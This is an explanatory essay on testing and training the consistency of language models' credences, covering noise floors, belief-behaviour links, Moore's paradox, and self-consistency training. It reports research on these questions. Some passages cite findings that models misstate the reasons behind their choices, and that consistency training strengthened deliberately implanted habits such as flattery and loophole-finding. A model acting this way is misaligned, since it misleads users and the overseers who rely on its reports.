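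The models may never have chosen anything. The rules kept them from writing their choice down, so it wasn't in the text available at later turns. A model asked for its choice may have picked one that fitted its answers so far, then picked again in the next copy. When the choice was in the context, the drift stopped. The results are better evidence that models can't keep an unwritten choice than that they change their minds about one.

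Luo and colleagues then trained a Qwen model to keep its probabilities for the ten numbers steady. Its drift rate fell from 37% to 14%, but it still contradicted itself in every game. Training it only to keep reporting the same choice hardly changed the drift rate, but cut the share of games with contradictions to 14%.

Another check compares a conversation with a single prompt. *Same Evidence, Different Answers* (2026) proposes that a model should reach the same answer whether it gets information over several turns or all at once. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) found that spreading a task over several turns lowered average accuracy by 36 percentage points across eight models, so at least that share of answers must have gone from right to wrong. GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek-V4 did much better on programming tasks, where they stayed at least 85% accurate in every multi-turn version.

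### Which models the findings cover

Many of the best-known results come from models that developers have since replaced.

| Test | Relation tested | Newest models tested |
|---|---|---|
| Potash | Conditional probability | GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 |
| Andrews and Sarkar | All relations within a set of forecasts | GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 |
| Yoon and colleagues | Negation | GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 |
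| *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* | Dialogue | GPT-5.6, DeepSeek-V4 |
| Gu and Chen | Negation and equivalent wordings | GPT-5.4 |
| Yuan and colleagues | Negation, implication and sets of alternatives | GPT-5.1 |
| Faghih and colleagues | Paraphrase | GPT-4.1, Qwen 3 |
| Luo and colleagues | Dialogue | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-v3.1 |
| Imran and colleagues | Updating | Pre-trained models up to 15 billion parameters |
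| Paleka and colleagues | Ten relations between forecasts | o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| Fluri and colleagues | Paraphrase, negation, implication and Bayes' theorem | GPT-4 |

The 47% rate of conflicting answers to paraphrases comes from small Qwen 3 models, and the drift in secret choices may be smaller or larger in the models people use now. The evidence on current models is strongest for probabilities. On that evidence, the best models are nearly coherent on simple questions and less so on questions that involve several linked claims.

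## What does an inconsistency score show about a model?

Suppose a tester asks a model how likely it is that Nassau Street runs roughly east-west, and gets the answer 0.7. In a separate conversation, the tester asks how likely it is that the street does *not* run that way, and gets 0.4. The answers add up to 1.1 instead of 1, so the model fails a negation check by 0.1.

The model may have conflicting beliefs about Princeton, as Lewis did. But there are at least five other explanations, and the tester has to ask more questions to choose between them.

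| Possible explanation | What the tester can do | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The answers vary by chance | Ask each question many times | The gap disappears from the averages |
| The model read a question differently | Reword it to leave only one reading | The gap disappears with the clearer wording |
| The answer format distorts the answers | Try other formats, and add questions with known answers | One format gives odd results even on easy questions |
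| The model has no belief on the matter | Ask for many related judgments and decisions | No single degree of belief predicts them |
| The model didn't use information it has | Put both questions in one conversation, or allow reasoning | The model works out the answer it had missed |
| The model has conflicting beliefs | Do all of the above, and watch what the model does | Both answers are stable, and the model acts on each |

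More than one of these can be true at once. A quick correction doesn't prove that the model had merely failed to use its information, because Lewis also corrected his beliefs quickly, and he had acted on each of them. So before comparing two answers, the tester should check whether the model acts on both.

### Ruling out noise

Say that each of the model's answers about Nassau Street varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 0.1, and that the runs are independent. The sum of two answers then has a standard deviation of

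$$\sqrt{0.1^2 + 0.1^2} \approx 0.14.$$

If the tester asks each question once, the sum of the two answers has a standard deviation of about 0.14. A miss of 0.1 is smaller than that, so it is no evidence of incoherence. Now suppose the tester asks each question 50 times and the averages are again 0.7 and 0.4. Each average has a standard deviation of $0.1/\sqrt{50} \approx 0.014$, and their sum has a standard deviation of 0.02. The same miss is now five standard deviations, and chance would almost never produce it.

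Asking about more streets doesn't help in the same way. Testers usually average the size of the misses, ignoring direction, so misses in opposite directions don't cancel out. Suppose a model's answers follow a bell curve around perfectly coherent averages, with a standard deviation of 0.1. With one sample of each answer, the model will miss by about 0.11 on average, whether the tester uses ten pairs of questions or ten thousand. With 50 samples of each answer, it would miss by only about 0.016. Both figures are examples of the *noise floor*, the score that a coherent model would get because of sampling alone.

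A tester can estimate the floor by repeating a question and comparing the answers. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked four models for the probability that a patient had a certain condition, five times for each patient. They also used a second prompt, which told the models that answers would be scored by squared error. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, changing the prompt moved the answers about as much as repeating it did. Only Llama 4 Scout's answers moved much more when the prompt changed, so only that model showed a clear effect of the new prompt.

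Andrews and Sarkar sampled one model repeatedly, and it nearly always gave the same answer, so noise could explain little of its incoherence. Even if a gap disappears on average, it is still a problem for a user who asks only once.

### Misread questions and broken formats

Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, ran into several of these problems while measuring how much money a bettor could extract from four small models (1.5 to 7 billion parameters), using questions in Russian and English. For three of the four, the largest apparent violations involved sentences with "if". In formal logic, "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false, but hardly anyone uses the words that way. A model that reads such a sentence as ordinary speech would look incoherent to a tester who reads it as logic. Dragonevskiy therefore left these results out of the main score.

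The answer formats caused more problems. Dragonevskiy read each credence from the probabilities of the answer's first token, and excluded questions where recognisable answers got less than half of the probability. In one format, a Cyrillic letter that labelled an option was also the first token of the Russian word for "true", and the answers came out reversed. In another, the first token was a marker for the model's reasoning mode instead of part of the answer. Answers from a third format, with numbered options, barely correlated with those from the other formats and flipped when an irrelevant sentence came first.

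The filter caught none of these faults because the models put plenty of probability on recognisable answers. Dragonevskiy found them by comparing answers to the same question across formats. If the study had used only the first format, the reversed answers might have looked coherent, because if the credences in a claim and its negation sum to 1, they still sum to 1 after both are reversed.

One failure in the study looks more like a lack of settled belief. The 7-billion-parameter model was almost perfectly coherent about capital cities and people's ages, but its typical violation on the heights of mountains and the lengths of rivers was between 0.43 and 0.48, out of a maximum of 0.5. Its answers there were confident but depended on how the question was put. A model that was merely unsure which of two mountains is higher could give a probability of 0.5 in every format and stay coherent.

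### One belief behind sixteen answers

A broader test for belief is whether one degree of belief explains many different answers. The economist Alex Smolin and the machine-learning researcher Bryan Wilder ran this test on nine models, from Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra, in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*.

The study used 500 cases in each of three domains. In the first, the model read about a patient and judged whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second, it read the transcript of a game of Werewolf, in which one player is secretly the werewolf and the others try to work out who it is. In the third, it read about a social science experiment and judged which of two groups would have the higher average result.

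Each case had 16 prompts. One asked for a numerical probability, two asked for a rougher judgment of likelihood, and the other 13 asked for decisions, such as whether to test the patient or vote against the player. Twelve of the decision prompts came in groups of three that should get the same answer. In one group, for example, the first prompt instructed the model to act if the probability was above $1/3$, the second described missing a real case as twice as bad as a false alarm, and the third offered a bet that would win two points or lose one. A decision-maker who cares only about the average result should say yes to all three if the probability is above $1/3$ and no if it is below.

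Smolin and Wilder then assumed that one hidden number $z$, between 0 and 1, lay behind all 16 answers to a case. For a yes-or-no decision $j$, the rule was

$$\log\frac{\Pr(\text{yes})}{\Pr(\text{no})} = \alpha_j + \beta_j \log\frac{z}{1-z}, \qquad \beta_j > 0.$$

The constants $\alpha_j$ and $\beta_j$ are the same for every patient or game, and only $z$ varies. Because $\beta_j$ is positive, a stronger belief always makes "yes" more likely. This restriction matters because, with a flexible enough rule, a single number could encode any pattern of answers.

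The researchers fitted the constants on some cases and tested them on others. For each new case, they inferred $z$ from the three likelihood judgments and used it to predict the 13 decisions, or inferred it from the decisions and predicted the judgments. For the most capable models, the predictions put pairs of cases in the right order 80–95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and accounted for 60–90% of the variance in the answers. Less capable models were much harder to predict. Adding a second hidden number made no detectable difference.

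A harder test was to predict answers in a domain, or under a framing of the decision, that was not used in the fitting. For the most capable models, the predictions still accounted for about 60–80% of the variance, but for weaker models they became much worse. The stated probability alone was also a good predictor. For the best models, it had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined.

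These results help with answers that seem to clash. Suppose a model says that a player is the werewolf with probability 0.6, and then turns down the bet that wins two points or loses one. At 0.6 the bet is worth

$$0.6 \times 2 - 0.4 \times 1 = 0.8$$

points on average, so the refusal looks like a contradiction. But the model might accept such bets whenever its belief is above 0.7, say, and refuse them whenever it is below. Then a single belief lies behind both answers, and the model expresses it on two different scales. Smolin and Wilder found this sort of pattern in weaker models, which often needed a stronger belief to accept a bet than to act on an equivalent instruction. In the strongest model the effect had largely gone.

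The clash may still be a fault. If the user has told the model the payoffs and wants the best average result, a model that refuses good bets serves the user badly. But fixing this doesn't require changing its estimate of who the werewolf is.

None of the 16 prompts was about the negation of a claim or anything that logically follows from one. A model could do well with one stable belief about which way Nassau Street runs, another about the railway and a third about whether the two are parallel, even if the three beliefs conflict. So the study is good evidence that capable models have something that works like a belief about each case, but it doesn't test whether those beliefs are consistent.

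Part of what looks like random variation between conversations comes from the model reaching different conclusions in them. Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about a case five separate times, and asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers to a case came from which piece of reasoning the model had written. The average of 50 answers therefore reflects what the trained network tends to say, but it may not match what the model concluded in any one conversation.

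### What models say and what they do

If a model's stated credence is a belief, it should reflect all the information the model uses when it acts. Yamin and colleagues tested this by asking a model for the probability that a patient had a condition and, in a separate conversation, asking it to diagnose the patient or defer. If the stated probability reflects all that information, then also knowing the diagnosis should not help us predict whether the patient has the condition.

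In all 16 combinations of model and medical task, the patient's condition could be predicted better from the model's diagnosis and stated probability together than from the stated probability alone, so the models had information that their stated probabilities left out. The improvement was small for most of the models. Adding the diagnosis reduced prediction error by 5–6% on average for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, and by 15% for Llama. In 15 of the 16 combinations, the models' diagnoses also showed no clear sign of moving in the wrong direction as the stated probability rose.

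Yamin and colleagues also ran a consistency check like Potash's on the probabilities of disease. The models failed it fairly often, and those whose stated beliefs best fitted their decisions did not reliably do best on it. A poor score on a consistency check is therefore only weak evidence that a model's stated beliefs are unrelated to what it does.

Models are less reliable about their reasons. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, gave models choices between two options, such as two drugs that differed in efficacy, safety, durability and how easily patients could stick to them. From 400 such problems they estimated how much weight a model gave to each attribute, and predicted its choices on 100 new ones. Across four small models, each with and without extended reasoning, the predictions were right 80.4% of the time. The attribute a model named as most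 important matched the one with the most estimated influence only 61% of the time.

Only some of these mismatches were close calls between two attributes. In 314 cases where the stated and estimated reasons differed, deleting the estimated one changed the model's choice 59% of the time, and deleting the stated one changed it 36% of the time. The models almost never named the symmetry of the packaging when it was one of the four attributes, so they weren't naming attributes at random. Freedman and Toni call what they found "superficial belief", a tendency regular enough to predict choices but only partly available to the model when it explains itself.

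They also asked the model, in a fresh conversation, to score how decisive each attribute was. These scores were more repeatable than the direct answers, but they didn't identify the estimated reason any more often. So an answer can be more consistent across repetitions without being any closer to what drives the model's behaviour.

A model might also pass a coherence test because it has read about the test. G. E. Moore noticed that it is absurd to assert "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is". Both halves could be true together, so a consistency check wouldn't catch the problem. The sentence is absurd to assert because asserting the first half implies that the speaker believes it.

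Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested 12 models on sentences of this kind. Most judged the sentences odder than ordinary ones but less odd than outright contradictions, as people do. They were also much more likely to accept a sentence when the speaker was only reading its first half aloud from a worksheet. This looks like an understanding of what assertion requires.

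But the models applied different standards as speakers and as listeners. Zheng and colleagues described someone whose evidence shows that it is raining but who believes that it isn't. The models answered that in this person's place they would say only that it was not raining, yet they included this person when asked who might utter Moore's sentence. Letting the models reason made such mismatches more common. Their written reasoning suggests that they were recalling a rule about the paradox, and some mentioned Moore by name in most of their answers. Each judgment might be defensible by itself, and the mismatch appears only when we compare the two roles.

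### Consistent and wrong

A model that answers 0.5 to every yes-or-no question passes the negation check perfectly and tells its user nothing. Compare it with a model that gives 0.9 to a claim and 0.2 to its negation, and suppose that nine out of ten claims it treats this way are true. When the claim is true, this model's Brier score is $0.1^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.05$, and when it is false the score is $0.9^2 + 0.8^2 = 1.45$. Its average is

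$$0.9 \times 0.05 + 0.1 \times 1.45 = 0.19,$$

while the model that always says 0.5 scores 0.50, so the incoherent model is far more accurate. Joyce's argument still applies to it, because credences of 0.85 and 0.15 would improve its score whether the claim is true or false. But they would improve it by only 0.005.

A model can also be consistently overconfident. If it gives a claim a probability of 1 and its negation a probability of 0, it passes the check even if the claim is false. Dragonevskiy found that the 7-billion-parameter model, whose overall incoherence was close to zero, was almost maximally confident on most questions, including questions about invented people and places. This extreme confidence accounted for part of its coherence.

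A model can also give the same wrong answer repeatedly. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed 265,000 answers by models in the GPT-4.1 family to hard questions in science and mathematics. On the multiple-choice science questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and in 48% of those cases the answer was wrong. GPT-4.1-mini agreed with itself less often and was right slightly more often. Agreement was still some evidence of truth, since it correlated with correctness for every model and type of question, but the correlation never exceeded 0.6. These models are now old, though a smaller check on Claude models up to Opus 4.7 found similar overconfidence.

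### Training models to agree with themselves

Developers could use consistency checks to train models as well as to test them. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that they should. Ordinary training scores one answer at a time, and nobody can spot a contradiction by looking at one answer. They propose adding a term that scores related answers together. If $\mathcal{L}$ measures how well the model does at its usual task and $\phi$ measures how well a group of answers fit together, training would maximise

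$$\mathcal{L} + \lambda \, \mathbb{E}[\phi],$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much consistency counts. They keep the first term because the second has useless solutions. For example, a model could avoid contradicting itself by becoming too cautious to commit to anything.

Dragonevskiy gives a reason to think that more text won't remove the inconsistency. Suppose half of all authors assert some claim and half deny it. 70% of those who assert it write formally, and 70% of those who deny it write informally. A perfect predictor of this text gives the claim a probability of 0.7 when the question is formal and 0.3 when it is informal. Someone could buy a ticket on the claim at 30 cents, sell one at 70 cents, and make 40 cents whether or not the claim is true. The predictor's answer depends on style because style is good evidence of what an author will say, even though the style of a user's question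 is no evidence of whether the claim is true. Since it already predicts the text perfectly, neither more data nor a larger network would make it consistent. This sharpens the conflict that Hofweber and colleagues described between learning the text and being truthful.

To make a model's credences more consistent, Dragonevskiy trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on facts and added a penalty equal to the profit a bettor could guarantee by betting against its answers. In the first experiment, the penalty almost eliminated violations of negation. But accuracy on new facts averaged 79%, compared with 86% for training on facts alone, and two of the four runs failed badly. When training failed, the model either moved every credence to 0.5 or gave extreme credences that were consistent with each other but no longer matched the truth.

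A second experiment added an *anchor*, a penalty for inaccurate credences in any of the bettor's claims whose truth was known. Each trained row in the table is an average over ten runs.

| Training | Typical violation of negation | Average profit from comparing formats | Accuracy on new facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.237 | 0.097 | 55.3% |
| Facts only | 0.282 | 0.116 | 83.2% |
| Facts, betting penalty and anchor | 0.0015 | 0.041 | 84.8% |

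Violations of negation fell by a factor of almost 200, while accuracy was 1.6 points higher than with facts alone, which is less than the usual difference between runs. Nearly all of the gain in accuracy came from training on facts. The consistency training made the model's answers more consistent with no measurable loss of accuracy, but Dragonevskiy accepts that it does not correct false beliefs. A flat-earther with coherent beliefs, for example, would give a bettor no way to profit from logic alone. One of four runs with a larger, 7-billion-parameter model collapsed under the same settings, though a small follow-up with different settings avoided the collapse.

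One popular method trains a model without any anchor by rewarding it for giving its own most common answer. Suppose a model gives the same wrong answer to a question 60% of the time and the correct answer 40% of the time. The wrong answer will usually be the one rewarded, so training makes it more common. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that a reward of this kind drives the probability of the model's most likely answer towards 1, whether or not it is right. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) proves that exploration that treats all answers alike can keep the correct answer from disappearing, but cannot move it ahead of a wrong majority answer.

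Average accuracy can still rise. Suppose that on 70% of questions the model gives the right answer 60% of the time, and on the rest it gives the right answer 40% of the time. Its accuracy is

$$0.7 \times 0.6 + 0.3 \times 0.4 = 0.54.$$

After complete training on its own votes, the model would be right on exactly the 70% of questions where the majority was right. But a user could get the same 70% from the untrained model by asking each question many times and taking the most common answer. Any further gain would have to come from the model applying what it learns on one question to another.

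Experiments suggest that this sometimes happens, but not reliably. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, found that voting improved only models that already had extra training in mathematics. A general model improved on science questions at first, but after 500 steps it collapsed to a single output. In *From the Inside Out* (2026), training on votes raised a model's agreement with itself faster than training on correct answers did, without a matching gain in accuracy. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) tries to explain the successes by looking at whole batches of questions. If the errors in a batch's votes have nothing in common, they may largely cancel out while the useful lessons add up.

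Making a model's outputs agree with each other is more likely to make them true when some of them are already accurate. In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained a model to imitate flips of 100 named coins, each with its own bias. The model learned to produce realistic flips but could not state the bias of many of the coins. The researchers then rewarded it for stating biases that fitted its own flips, without telling it the true ones. On the 40 coins used for this training, its statements went from worse than a constant guess to accounting for 60% of the variance in the true biases. Its statements also became more accurate for ten coins left out of this training. This worked because the model's flips already reflected the true biases. If it had learned to imitate the coins badly, the same training would have taught it to state biases that matched its inaccurate flips.

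An inconsistency score also depends on which answers a developer compares. A model that agrees with whatever its user thinks will give different answers to users with different opinions, so a check that varies the user's opinion would count against it. Other checks might not penalize the habit. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) tested several consistency training methods on models that researchers had deliberately given bad habits. The training weakened some habits, such as finding loopholes in a task, but strengthened others, especially flattery. The habits that got stronger tended to be those that stayed stable when the training changed the prompts.

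### Three uses of a score

Suppose a company finds that its model contradicts itself on 15% of pairs of related questions, with each question asked in a separate conversation. The company could tell users how far to rely on the model's answers, criticise the model, or set its engineers a goal of reducing the figure to 5%.

A model's inconsistency is worth reporting to users even if the model can't do better or has no beliefs. If a railway timetable gives two arrival times for the same train, passengers need to know, though the timetable isn't irrational. For this purpose, the test should resemble the way people will use the model. A hospital that asks each question once, in its own wording, should care whether answers vary between runs or with the phrasing, even if neither kind of variation reflects a belief.

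Criticising the model requires more evidence, and how much more depends on the criticism. To say that its beliefs are defective, in the sense of Steinberger's evaluations, we need to show that it has beliefs and that the conflicting ones belong to a single believer. We don't need to show that it could have avoided the conflict, just as we didn't for Nadia's two mathematical credences. To say that the model should have noticed the conflict, we also need to show that it could have, because "ought implies can" applies to this second criticism.

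If the believer is a single conversation, the company's test supports neither criticism, because it compares the answers of two believers. To find fault with either believer, the company would have to ask both questions in one conversation, or in sessions linked by saved notes, and give the model a chance to work out how the questions are related. If the model still contradicted itself, the complaint would be much stronger.

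A target for the engineers is reasonable only if they can meet it by changing the training, the software or the prompts, but the model doesn't have to be able to correct itself. The company can therefore reasonably aim for fewer contradictions between conversations, even if the model isn't at fault in any of those conversations. It can't reasonably demand perfect coherence, because no finite system could be perfectly coherent and also respond properly to all its evidence.

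The engineers should also watch accuracy. Joshua could have become coherent about his coin by moving to 0.5 and 0.5, but he would have lost what he knew. They should also keep some kinds of question out of training and use them for testing, because a model might learn the form of the test instead of the relation behind it. Dragonevskiy tried this on a second model, using a phrasing of negations that was absent from its training. Most of the improvement carried over to the new wording. Violations rose from almost nothing to 0.005, still 24 times lower than for a model trained without the betting penalty.

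### What to report with a score

The 15% figure alone supports few conclusions. Readers also need to know how much inconsistency random variation alone would produce, which depends on how many times the tester asked each question and how much the answers varied. This applies to contradiction rates as well as average misses, since random variation can turn a "yes" into a "no".

Readers also need to know which answers came from the same conversation. Asking the questions in separate conversations measures how well the trained network's answers fit together, while asking them in one conversation measures whether the model can keep track of what it has said. The report should also give the exact wording and answer format, because a summary would have hidden the faults that Dragonevskiy found.

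Letting a model reason for longer before it answers can raise or lower its consistency score. In Gu and Chen's tests, extra reasoning made one model much more consistent but lowered another's score on some questions. A score from immediate one-word answers is therefore weak evidence of how consistent the same model would be with more reasoning, and a user who will pay for that reasoning needs a score measured with it.

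Finally, a score is hard to judge without knowing how people do on the same questions. In Sommer and Lombrozo's study, 20.5% of people contradicted themselves with the questions in one order and 8% in the other. A model that contradicted itself in 12% of runs would look more consistent than the first group and less consistent than the second. The testing conditions also have to match. People remember what they said a minute ago, so their answers in one sitting are a fair comparison for a model that sees all the questions in one conversation. If the model gets each question in a new conversation, a fairer comparison would be people who answer the questions weeks apart.
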